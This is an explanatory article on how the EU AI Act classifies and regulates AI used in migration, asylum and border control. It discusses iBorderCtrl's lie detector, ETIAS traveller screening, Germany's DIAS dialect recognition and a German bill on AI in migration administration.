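# AI in migration, asylum and border control under Annex III, point 7 of the EU AI Act

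## What point 7 covers and what the high-risk label requires

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Point 7 of its Annex III lists four uses of AI by public authorities in migration, asylum and border control: detecting lies, assessing the risk a person poses, helping to examine applications, and detecting or identifying people. Systems built for these purposes count as "high-risk". The Act does not ban them, but those who build or use them must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

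The Act sorts AI mainly by purpose. Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices, including some kinds of social scoring and crime prediction. The next tier is high-risk AI. A system can fall into this tier as a safety component of a regulated product (Annex I) or as a stand-alone system for a use listed in Annex III. Chatbots and synthetic media carry lighter transparency duties, and most other AI carries few or none. Annex III covers eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice, and only the uses listed within each area can qualify as high-risk under it. Software that forecasts how many officers a border post will need is AI in border management, but it is not high-risk because staffing forecasts are not on the list.

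Recital 60, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, sets out why migration, asylum and border control are on the high-risk list. People in these procedures are often vulnerable and depend on what the authority does, so accuracy, non-discrimination and transparency are especially important for protecting their rights, including privacy, international protection and good administration. The recital also states that Member States and EU bodies should not use AI to get around the 1951 Refugee Convention or to breach non-refoulement, the rule against returning people to places where they face persecution or serious harm.

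### The four uses

The entries run as follows, each with an example from the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a page of its AI Act help desk:

- **7(a)** covers polygraphs "or similar tools". Example: software that analyses an applicant's voice during a visa interview and gives the consular officer indicators of truthfulness.
- **7(b)** covers systems that assess a risk posed by a person who intends to enter a Member State or has already entered. The text names security, irregular migration and health. Example: a score that border guards use to decide whom to send for a second check.
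- **7(c)** covers systems that assist authorities in examining applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and related complaints, as regards the applicant's eligibility. Assessing the reliability of evidence is part of this. Example: a tool that rates the plausibility of an applicant's account.
- **7(d)** covers systems that detect, recognise or identify people in the context of migration, asylum or border control, except for the verification of travel documents. Example: live facial recognition at a crossing point.

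The scope of these words is partly open to interpretation. Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines on it by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed that deadline. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) followed on 19 May. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance-software vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final text by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December 2026, so the draft's readings could still change, and they are not binding in any case. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though it expects national supervisors to follow the Commission's approach.

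### Limits in the wording

All four entries concern systems for use by or on behalf of competent public authorities, or by EU bodies. The European Commission counts border guards, consulates, asylum and return authorities, and appeal bodies, including courts, as competent authorities. Among EU bodies, it names Frontex (the border agency), the EU's asylum agency and eu-LISA, which runs the shared databases. A private company acts "on behalf of" an authority when the authority has delegated work to it or asked for its support in specific cases. This doesn't include a company that acts to meet its own legal obligations, such as the Commission's example of an accounting firm that screens for money laundering. A system that a contractor uses to assess visa files for a consulate would therefore fall under point 7, while one that an airline uses to screen passengers, to avoid penalties for carrying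 people without papers, would probably fall outside it.

The systems must also be "intended" for the listed use. Under Article 3(12), the intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses it, and an authority can be both. The provider has to classify the system before releasing it, even if no one ever uses it. A maritime surveillance system sold only for search and rescue falls outside point 7, but it would fall within point 7 if it were also sold for border control.

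This gives providers some say over their own classification, but an authority cannot avoid the high-risk rules by buying a general tool and repurposing it. Under Article 25, anyone who turns a system to a high-risk purpose that its maker did not intend becomes the provider, with all the provider's duties. The article, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the original maker to share documentation and technical access with the new provider, unless the maker has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. An asylum office that used a general-purpose chatbot to assess claims would therefore become a provider, and it might get little help if the chatbot's maker had ruled out such changes.

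The last limit is that point 7 applies to these systems only "in so far as their use is permitted under relevant Union or national law". Putting lie detectors on the high-risk list does not make it lawful to use one at a border, even if the system meets every technical requirement of the Act. The authority still needs a legal basis in other law, and it has to comply with data protection law, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the rules on asylum, visas and borders. Recital 63 repeats this, with polygraphs as one of its examples.

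### The provider's duties

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself. Throughout the system's life, the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, test the system and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For the people and places the system will deal with, the training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A speech tool for asylum interviews, for example, needs recordings of the languages and dialects applicants speak.

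Providers must also look for bias, which can require data on ethnic origin or religion that EU law normally bars them from processing. Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added, lets them use such data for this purpose if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

The provider must document how the system meets the requirements and design it to log events automatically so that its actions can be traced later. The provider must also give the authority instructions for use that explain what the system can do and where it fails. The design must allow an officer to interpret and override the system's output, stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Two people must normally confirm a match from remote biometric identification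 (identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparison with a database), although the law can waive this for migration authorities.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider has to declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum. For now, the provider largely decides how often a tool may be wrong about an applicant's region of origin before it becomes unacceptable, though technical standards are supposed to limit that discretion.

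The provider must also have a quality management system, register the AI system in an EU database, monitor it after release, and report serious incidents.

### The authority's duties as deployer

An authority that uses another party's system has fewer duties. Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions and to assign oversight to staff with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and representative. It must monitor the system and keep the logs for at least six months. If it suspects a risk, it must suspend the system and alert the provider and the supervisor. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that it finds is missing from the database.

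Before first using the system, the authority must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. It must describe the procedure in which it will use the system, and how long and how often it will do so. It must also identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harm they risk, and set out its human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. If the authority has already done a data protection impact assessment, the Digital Omnibus lets it reuse the relevant parts.

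The form of this assessment is not yet settled. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft template in November 2026, with feedback open until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority, which supervises the Act at national level. Article 27 requires deployers to notify this authority but not to wait for its approval, so a worrying assessment does not by itself stop a deployment.

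Article 26(11) also requires authorities that deploy a high-risk system to tell people when it makes or helps make decisions about them, with separate rules for law enforcement. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to anyone subject to a decision based on the system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused asylum seeker could ask the authority what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right does not cover the model or its training data, and other EU or national law can restrict it.

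### Who checks conformity

In a conformity assessment, a provider establishes before release that its system meets the requirements. For most of point 7 the provider does this alone, so an asylum office that develops its own tool assesses that tool itself. Article 43(2) prescribes this procedure, called "internal control", for all systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III. The provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that the design process and the monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking.

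In its draft guidelines, the European Commission describes a stricter requirement for biometrics. If a point 7 system also falls under point 1 of Annex III, which covers remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, it "will be subject to a third-party conformity assessment".

That is wrong as a general rule. Under Article 43(1), the provider of a point 1 system may choose between internal control and an outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards (official technical standards that carry a presumption of compliance) or the Commission's common specifications. The outside assessment is compulsory only where these do not exist, where the provider has not applied them in full, or where the EU has published a standard with a restriction, in which case it is compulsory only for the restricted part. The Digital Omnibus replaced Article 43(3) but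 did not change this choice.

The Commission's sentence describes the present situation fairly well. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. A provider of border facial recognition could not yet cover the other requirements with harmonised standards, and without common specifications it would need the outside assessment. Once the remaining standards are published, the provider can choose to forgo that assessment.

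When a third party assesses a system, the provider normally chooses a notified body, an independent organisation accredited to assess products. For systems that immigration or asylum authorities or EU bodies will put into service, Article 43(1) gives that role to the market surveillance authority. In this field, that is the national data protection authority or a body with equivalent independence, and for EU bodies it is the European Data Protection Supervisor. The same office would then approve a system before release and supervise it afterwards.

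For everything else in point 7, supervision comes after the fact. Equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation, and since the Digital Omnibus they request it through the market surveillance authority. Each Member State decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

### The filter mechanism

A system can match one of the four uses and still escape the high-risk class, through Article 6(3). The Commission calls this the filter mechanism. It works in steps:

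1. The provider establishes that the intended purpose matches a listed use. Having a human take the final decision makes no difference at this stage, because it does not change what the system is for.
2. It checks for profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as reliability, behaviour or movements. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and the filter is closed to it.
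3. If there is no profiling, the system must meet at least one of four conditions. It performs a narrow procedural task; it improves the result of a human activity already completed; it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter; or it performs a task preparatory to an assessment.
4. The provider documents its reasoning before release and registers the system in the EU database, in this field in a section closed to the public. The Digital Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty.

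No one approves the provider's assessment in advance, but a market surveillance authority can ask for the documentation, reclassify the system and impose penalties if the provider misclassified it to avoid the rules. The conditions are meant to exempt only systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission wants them read narrowly because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. Sorting scanned visa documents into fixed folders qualifies for the exception, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful" does not. Several modules that jointly shape a decision count as one system, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk label by splitting a tool into harmless-looking parts.

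Under point 7(b), a tool that assigns a risk score to a named traveller profiles that person almost by definition, so the filter will rarely be available. It will be available more often under point 7(c), where much of the work is clerical.

A tool that only transcribes asylum interviews falls outside 7(a) because it is not a lie detector. It plays a part in examining the application under 7(c), but the European Commission treats transcription as a preparatory task that the filter can exempt. If the tool also marks passages where the applicant seems less credible, it loses the exemption because it is evaluating the person and the evidence. If it infers deception from the voice, it comes under 7(a) as well. This distinction is reasonably clear, but it assumes that transcription is neutral. The interview may be the main evidence in an asylum case, and a misheard date can later look like a contradiction.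 The provider of an exempt transcription tool has no duty under the Act to measure or declare how often such errors happen.

### When the rules start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, moved the start for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The legislators said they delayed the rules because standards, guidance and national supervisors were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive. According to the European Parliament, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and the European standards bodies missed both dates.

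The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III (classification, the requirements for systems, and the duties of providers and deployers). Article 86, on the right to an explanation, is outside those sections and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not yet apply. People therefore probably cannot rely on the right before December 2027, though a court could disagree.

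Systems already in use have longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act's rules apply to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, which include nearly everything in point 7, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. AI components of the EU's large shared databases have a later deadline. The prohibitions in Article 5 apply throughout.

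According to recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus, the grace period applies to the type and model of a system rather than to each copy. For example, if one border post lawfully puts a risk-scoring tool into service in November 2027, other posts can install the same model in 2029. None of them has to meet the high-risk requirements before August 2030 as long as the design stays the same.

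## Lie detectors and risk scores for travellers: iBorderCtrl and ETIAS

The EU funded the development of an automated lie detector for its borders several years before it regulated such tools under point 7(a). The project, iBorderCtrl (Intelligent Portable Border Control System), ran from September 2016 to August 2019. AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*, a profile by a group that studies automated decision-making, gives the cost as €4,501,877.50, all from the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme. Manchester Metropolitan University developed the lie detector. The other partners included technology companies and the police or border guards of Hungary, Latvia and Poland.

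### How the interview worked

Travellers registered at home by uploading a picture of their passport and answering questions from an animated border guard while a webcam recorded their faces. They then received a QR code. At the border, an officer scanned the code, took fingerprints, compared the traveller's face with the passport and saw a score out of 100 for truthfulness. A separate tool combined this score with the other checks to sort travellers by risk. The officer made the decision. The interview was voluntary during the trial.

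O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018) describe the lie detector in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*. Neural networks find the face and eyes in each video frame and record their state, for example a half-closed left eye. The software summarises 38 of these measurements, called channels, over one second, and a final network gives that second a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). An answer's score is the average of its one-second scores. The software classes the answer as truthful if its score is −0.05 or lower, deceptive if it is +0.05 or higher, and "unknown" if it is in between.

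The network learns which combinations of movements to treat as signs of lying from recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth. The developers see this as an advantage over methods that rely on a single sign, such as an averted gaze. Learning this way also means an officer could not tell a traveller why the system had flagged them.

### What the tests found

The developers' accuracy figures come from a laboratory experiment with 32 volunteers, who each packed a suitcase and then answered 13 questions from a still picture of a border guard. Fifteen told the truth under their own names. The other 17 had a false identity and carried a forbidden item in the suitcase, such as soap powder standing in for drugs.

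The network classified almost 97% of the test material correctly when its training data included other footage of the same people. When the researchers held back one liar and one truth-teller at a time and tested the network only on them, its average accuracy over nine such pairs fell to 73.66% for liars and 75.55% for truth-tellers. Only these lower figures are relevant to a border, where every traveller is new to the system. Individual results ranged from 10% to 100%, and five of the 18 were at 50% or below. O'Shea and colleagues warned that they had too little data and an unbalanced sample. Twenty-two of the volunteers were men and 22 were white Europeans, although the system was meant for people from outside the EU.

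Border guards tried the system in Hungary, Latvia and Greece, in two phases of field trials that could have produced better evidence. *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, the final summary in the EU's CORDIS research database, mentions "very interesting and promising results" but contains no accuracy figures. According to AlgorithmWatch, the detailed results were still unavailable more than five years after the project ended.

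The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) made one individual result public. A reporter took the interview before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. She answered honestly, but the system judged four of her 16 answers to be false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian officer told her that the result suggested further checks, though no one carried them out. She saw the result only after filing a data access request. This single case does not establish an error rate, but it shows how easily a traveller could remain unaware of a false result.

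Scientists have also questioned the theory behind the tool. *Borderline decisions?* (Minkin and Brandner, 2024) traces it to the psychologist Paul Ekman's idea that brief, involuntary facial movements can reveal that someone is lying. Other psychologists think these movements may instead show suppressed emotion, or that emotional expression varies with culture. O'Shea and colleagues reply that their system needs no such theory because it learns from examples. Minkin and Brandner partly accept this, agreeing that a disputed theory would not matter much if the tool were accurate enough.

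They doubt that it is. Untrained people tell lies from truth about 54% of the time, but trained parole officers in one study managed 76.7%, slightly more than the tool. The comparison is rough because the studies used different people and lies, but no published result shows that the tool would do better than a trained officer.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a tool that kept its 75% accuracy at a real border would mostly flag honest people. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 travellers lie and the tool is right 75% of the time for both liars and truth-tellers. It would flag 75 liars and miss 25, but it would also flag a quarter of the 9,900 honest travellers, or 2,475 people. Only about 3% of the 2,550 people flagged would be lying.

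Because liars are rare, even an accurate lie detector can produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 travellers were lying, a tool that correctly classified 99% of liars and 99% of honest travellers would flag 99 people from each group, so half its alarms would be false.

With the numbers above, an officer who checks flagged travellers will find three times as many liars as one who picks people at random, and a defender of the tool could add that a flag only leads to a closer look. But a quarter of all honest travellers would face extra questioning by an officer who had the flag as a reason to doubt them, and the 25 liars the tool missed might get less attention than they would have without it.

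### The Breyer case

Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist who became a Member of the European Parliament, tried to obtain the project's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. In January 2019 the EU's research agency, which managed the grant, released some and withheld the rest, mainly to protect the partners' commercial interests. Breyer sued the agency in March.

*Breyer Case*, a summary by the law firm De Bandt, covers both judgments. In December 2021 the EU's General Court annulled part of the agency's refusal (T-158/19). It found that the agency had not fully examined the request for documents on the project's authorisation and had released too little about its implementation. The court accepted the commercial-interests exception for other material, and Breyer appealed, arguing that the public interest in disclosure should prevail.

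The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023 (C-135/22 P). It held that EU funding can create a genuine public interest in a project's documents, but is not enough by itself to override commercial interests. The Court also corrected the lower court's reasoning on fundamental rights, although this did not change the outcome. It held that the partners' duty to respect those rights did not prove that they had done so, and could not justify refusing documents that would allow the public to check.

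Patrick Breyer obtained about 45 documents, many of them heavily redacted. AlgorithmWatch later repeated the request and found the passages on false positives, profiling and stigmatisation largely blacked out. In his press release *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, Breyer argues that the released parts prove everyone involved knew the tool would be illegal and unethical. He was a party to the case, and the redactions make his claim hard for others to check.

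The AI Act would not have given him much more, since providers must show their technical documentation to supervisors and not to the public.

### High-risk, but not banned

iBorderCtrl's lie detector would fall under point 7(a) if it were offered to border guards today. The Commission's draft guidelines include tools that infer deception from the voice, face, gaze, posture or body heat under this point. The filter mechanism does not exempt them, because a credibility score evaluates the person. A tool that analyses faces may also fall under point 1, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions from biometric data.

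A lie detector intended for law enforcement authorities falls under point 6(b) instead of 7(a). A consulate interviewing visa applicants would use it under 7(a), and a police unit questioning suspected smugglers at the border would use it under 6(b). The technical requirements are the same, but the rules on informing people differ. Some border police do both kinds of work, so the provider would have to look at the purpose of the interview to determine which point applies.

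The Commission did not treat these tools as prohibited because, according to its draft, none of the bans in Article 5 covers lie detection as such. The ban on exploiting vulnerable people applies only if a system materially distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A tool that wrongly classifies stress as deceit does not normally change how people act. The ban on real-time remote biometric identification does not apply either, because a lie detector does not look anyone up in a database. Article 5 also bans emotion recognition, but only at work and in education.

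This reading of Article 5 is plausible, but it does not address the argument that the legislators should have gone further, as Parliament's negotiating position did. High-risk rules work best when a provider can find and correct a system's faults. To test a lie detector properly, the provider would need recordings of real travellers and reliable knowledge of which ones had lied, and border authorities seldom have that knowledge. The provider could instead test the system on staged lies, declare an accuracy of 75% and argue that this was "appropriate", since the Act sets no minimum.

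On the present evidence, border authorities would lose little from a ban, and travellers would not have to challenge each use in court. The main argument against a ban is that, even without one, an authority needs a legal basis in other law, and a court could find that a particular use violates fundamental rights. A ban would also rule out a future tool that worked, but no one has shown that such a tool is close, and the EU could amend the ban if one appeared.

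### How ETIAS will screen travellers

Point 7(b), on risk assessment, could affect many more people. According to the Government of the Netherlands, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will require travellers from 59 visa-exempt countries to get permission online before a short stay in any of 30 European countries. An authorisation will cost €20 and last up to three years.

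ETIAS is not yet in operation. The EU had planned to launch it in the last quarter of 2026 but postponed it in August without setting a new date. *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely* (Corry, 2026) attributes the delay to technical failures in the Entry/Exit System, the database that records border crossings by non-EU travellers. Rowland (2026) reported in *ETIAS* in mid-October that there was still no date and that a launch in 2026 was unlikely.

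Under Regulation (EU) 2018/1240, screening will work as follows:

1. **Application.** The traveller gives personal and passport details, address, education, occupation and first destination. The form also asks about certain criminal convictions, stays in conflict zones and orders to leave a country. It does not ask for medical information.
2. **Database checks.** The central system looks for matches in EU databases on alerts, visas, border crossings and criminal convictions, in Europol data and on a watchlist of people linked to terrorism or other serious crime. The regulation also provides for checks against two Interpol databases, but the *ETIAS Info Pack* (2026) lists the claim that applications go through international databases as a common media error.
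3. **Screening rules.** The system compares the application with risk indicators for security, illegal immigration and epidemics.
4. **First result.** If nothing matches, the system issues the authorisation automatically. If something does, staff at the ETIAS Central Unit, which is part of Frontex, check that the match really concerns the applicant.
5. **Manual review.** A confirmed match goes to a national unit, which can ask for documents or an interview. It must assess the applicant individually and may not refuse automatically because of a risk indicator. Some database matches leave it no choice, such as an alert that bars the person from entry.
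6. **Refusal and appeal.** The national unit must state the ground for a refusal. The applicant can appeal in the country that refused, under its national law.

The ETIAS regulation defines the screening rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling". Frontex staff will build each risk indicator from a combination of age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. They may not base an indicator on age or sex alone, or use information that reveals characteristics such as race or religion. Nationality and city of residence can still be close proxies for ethnic origin.

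Some of the evidence behind the indicators will come from ETIAS itself, because the regulation allows the Commission to define risks based on a group's unusual rate of overstaying or refusal, including refusal of ETIAS authorisations. If an indicator leads to more manual reviews for one group, that group may receive more refusals, which could then appear to confirm the indicator.

### Whether ETIAS contains AI

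The screening rules may not count as AI. Under Article 3(1) of the AI Act, an AI system infers from its input how to generate an output, and recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written by people. A program that checks whether an applicant matches a combination of age, nationality and occupation chosen by Frontex staff would probably fall outside the definition, even though it profiles people.

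A rule-based system can still be high-risk if AI helps to produce the indicators it uses. The European Commission gives the example of an AI module that calculates group statistics, such as overstay rates by route and season, and a rule engine that applies them to named travellers. Neither is high-risk alone, because the AI module produces no personal scores and the rule engine is not AI. But the Commission treats the combination as high-risk under point 7(b), because together they assess the risk a person poses.

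This is close to the design of ETIAS. Its regulation refers to correlations between applicants' answers and later overstays, but does not specify how analysts find them. If they calculate simple rates, ETIAS may stay outside the AI Act. If they use machine learning to search for risky combinations and feed these into the screening rules, point 7(b) should apply. The AI components might still have until the end of 2030 to comply.

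### Where risk assessment stops

Point 7(b) applies only to systems whose output concerns an identifiable person. According to the European Commission, it does not cover software that forecasts migration flows from aggregate data, or a tool that identifies an incoming flight as a health risk, provided that everyone on board has to take the same test. If the tool selects individual passengers for testing, it falls within 7(b).

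Vehicle checks can fall on either side of this boundary, even though passengers may have much the same experience. Suppose a system reads licence plates and detects that a car took unusually long between two points. The system is high-risk if it alerts guards that a named traveller may be an irregular migrant, but not if it sends the car for a technical inspection without assessing the driver or passengers, even if guards routinely question them as well.

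Rights groups object that a forecast can cause harm even if it identifies no one. A government expecting more arrivals on a route could send patrols to turn people back or close the crossing, which might push some people onto a more dangerous route. An error in the forecast could also leave reception centres short of beds. The Commission's boundary is partly reasonable, because duties such as explaining a decision to the person concerned make little sense for a regional forecast. But requirements to test the forecast, document its limits and consider foreseeable harm would make sense, and point 7(b) imposes none of them.

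### When a risk score is prohibited

Article 5 prohibits some risk scores regardless of safeguards. Its ban on social scoring covers systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to certain kinds of unfavourable treatment. According to the draft guidelines, the ban could cover a general trustworthiness score for migrants built from physiological reactions, online activity or other personal data.

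The Commission does not think an ordinary visa score meets this test. It classifies a system that ranks applicants by their predicted risk of overstaying, using nationality and similar proxies, as high-risk. In its view, the ban would apply only if the system scored general social behaviour over time and across contexts, to the person's detriment. This seems narrower than the Act, which also prohibits social scores that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, even within a single context. The Commission also classifies a tool that infers someone's intention to migrate from recent online searches as high-risk, and considers it prohibited only if it also amounts to social scoring or banned crime prediction.

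The ban on individual crime prediction covers systems that assess a person's risk of committing an offence solely from profiling or personality traits. It could cover a border tool meant to detect "criminal intent" from someone's gaze or speech. It usually wouldn't cover a tool that predicts overstays, because overstaying is often an administrative violation rather than a crime. Some Member States make irregular entry a crime, however, and the ban might apply there to a tool that predicts it from a traveller's profile alone.

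### The ruling on passenger data

The EU Court of Justice considered automated traveller screening in June 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). The case concerned the Passenger Name Record Directive, under which airlines give booking data to national units that search for terrorists and serious criminals. These units check the data against databases and "pre-determined" criteria.

The Court held that this wording rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review. It added that staff might be unable to tell why an opaque system had flagged a passenger. They would then be unable to review the match properly, and the passenger could lose the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the EU Charter. The judgment also cites figures from 2018 and 2019 showing that human review found no valid match for at least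 five out of six people flagged by the automated checks.

The ruling does not automatically apply to ETIAS, because it interprets a different law with a narrower purpose and relies heavily on the word "pre-determined". But the ETIAS regulation also requires staff to set the risk indicators and assess them in advance, which would be difficult to reconcile with a system that rewrote them by itself. The reasoning about effective remedies applies more easily, since the Charter covers ETIAS too and a rejected applicant needs to know what to challenge.

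The Court objected to systems that change without human control, which does not rule out other uses of machine learning. For example, the ruling does not clearly forbid analysts from training a model on past overstays, reviewing the patterns it finds and turning some into fixed indicators. The national unit would still have to be able to explain to an applicant why an indicator matched and why that justified a refusal.

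## Tools for deciding applications and for detecting people at borders

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF), which decides asylum claims, has used software since 2017 to estimate applicants' origin from the way they speak. Many asylum seekers have no passport, and their claims often depend on their country of origin. A tool that helps establish an applicant's country of origin falls under point 7(c), which covers the examination of applications.

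### Dialect recognition at the BAMF

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees uses software called DIAS to recognise asylum applicants' dialects. Opposition MPs describe the process in questions printed in the federal government's reply, *Einsatz der Dialekterkennungssoftware DIAS im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Bundesregierung, 2026). They say that the applicant speaks into a telephone for about two minutes, describing a picture in their native language, and that DIAS compares the recording with its speech models and reports how probable each dialect is. According to the government, officers use the result to ask targeted questions in the asylum interview, but the result can neither confirm nor refute what applicants say about their origin.

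The BAMF first used DIAS mainly for Arabic speakers, about 18,500 times in the first two years. By July 2018 it had spent around €2 million on the tool. It added Dari, Persian and Pashto in July 2022, but stopped testing native Pashto speakers in April 2023 to speed up the many Afghan cases. The MPs found this odd because the government says the tool makes officers' work easier.

In a reply to a freedom of information request, the BAMF (2022) gave a recognition rate of about 85% for the Arabic models. It also wrote that an evaluation was still planned, although it had earlier expected results in the second quarter of 2018. The harm from errors is hard to judge from the recognition rate alone, because it depends on which dialects the models confuse. Mistaking a Syrian dialect for an Iraqi one could make an honest applicant look like a liar, while a mix-up between two Syrian dialects may not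 matter.

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 applicants who say they are Syrian are telling the truth, and that every error assigns the speaker to another country. An error rate of 15% would wrongly flag about 140 honest applicants, compared with at most 50 flagged correctly. As with lie detectors, most of the people flagged would be telling the truth. People in different countries can also speak the same dialect, so even a correct result does not establish nationality.

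The government calls the DIAS result one indication among several and says it cannot be the only basis for a decision. The MPs reply that it often has a large influence because officers tend to treat such tools as infallible. Verfassungsblog (2026) adds that applicants can find out so little about tools like DIAS that they struggle to challenge them. Settling the dispute over the result's influence would require comparing decisions in similar cases with and without a DIAS report.

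The dispute matters less for classification. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission counts speech analysis as high-risk under 7(c) if officers use the inferred origin when reasoning about eligibility, including to decide what to investigate further. DIAS fits this description even if it only prompts questions. It does not fall under 7(a), because it infers origin, not deception. Because DIAS is already in service, it may not have to meet the high-risk requirements until August 2030.

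### The German AI bill

A bill before the German parliament would let migration authorities develop tools that learn from whole case files. The KI-Migrationsverwaltungsgesetz (AI Migration Administration Act, Bundestag paper 21/8275) covers visas and residence permits as well as asylum. The cabinet approved it in late July 2026 (Welfens, Flesch and Quante 2026, *Germany's Draft Law on AI in Migration Raises Rights and Bias Concerns*). A Bundestag committee heard experts on 23 November. The Bundestag was still debating the bill on 26 November (Köver and Biselli 2026, *Automatisiert ins Risiko*).

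The German government's draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (Bundesregierung, 2026), argues for using AI in migration administration on the grounds that applications keep rising, that tight budgets and a shortage of skilled workers rule out hiring more staff, and that authorities apply the law inconsistently. Officers would still make every decision. An earlier paper by the foreign and interior ministries, *Künstliche Intelligenz in Visumverfahren und Migrationsverwaltung* (Auswärtiges Amt/BMI, 2025), also gives security as a reason: pattern recognition could expose smuggling networks and people who abuse visa invitations.

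The bill has three main parts:

- **Training.** Authorities could use personal data from their procedures to develop, train and test AI, including systems they buy and train further. This extends to sensitive data, such as religion, health and sexual orientation, with safeguards from German data protection law. Authorities would not have to anonymise the data if this was impossible, took disproportionate effort or made the results much worse. The government argues that real names can be useful because they may indicate a person's region, social background or religion.
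- **Monitoring of procedures.** Software would search completed cases for patterns, such as whether people with certain characteristics are refused unusually often. Authorities could not use the results for profiling. They would have to leave out biometric data unless this was impractical, for example with the photo in a scanned passport.
- **Internet matching.** If an authority had concrete reasons to doubt a statement that mattered to the decision, software could compare it with public data online. This includes social media posts that anyone can read after registering, but not private messages or biometric data. An officer would have to assess the result.

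According to the government, one possible ground for doubt is a dialect that does not match the region the applicant claims to come from. An error by DIAS could therefore lead to a search of the applicant's social media.

### What the experts said

The experts' views ranged from clear approval to complete rejection, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zu KI in der Migrationsverwaltung umstritten* (2026). MiGAZIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Asylverfahren* (2026) reports that Joscha Rasch, of Hesse's interior ministry, considered training on existing data essential for faster and more consistent decisions. Local government associations also expected relief but asked for shared tools, clear responsibilities and high security standards.

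Yana Gospodinova of the Catholic charity Caritas warned that a system trained on past decisions could repeat their errors. In the first half of 2026, 5,338 people whom the BAMF had initially refused later received protection. Courts ordered this in 3,529 cases, and the BAMF changed its own decision in the other 1,809. Some of these corrections may reflect new circumstances rather than mistakes, but they still support Caritas's argument that agreement with past decisions is a poor measure of an AI tool's quality. Training on final outcomes would help only partly, because a wrong refusal usually stays in the data if the applicant does not appeal.

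Alexander Steen, a computer scientist at the University of Greifswald, pointed out that researchers have recovered names and other personal information from trained language models. Deleting the training data may therefore not be enough to protect applicants. He also warned that internet searches could reveal sensitive information to third parties. A query linking a person's name to a persecuted political group, for example, could be dangerous if it reached the wrong people.

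The bill requires authorities to prevent discriminatory algorithms. *KI in Asylverfahren* (Nicolaus, 2026) quotes Eric Töpfer of the German Institute for Human Rights, who objected that the bill does not specify how to measure discrimination or who should check for it. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. But it does not say how to measure discrimination either, and it does not cover the simpler rule-based software that the bill also allows.

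Such software can do serious harm. Nicolaus describes how the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits after using a faulty automated risk assessment, which did not involve AI but used nationality as an indicator. In MiGAZIN's *KI in Asylverfahren* (2026), 37 organisations warn that the German plans could also lead to discrimination and to errors that are hard to trace.

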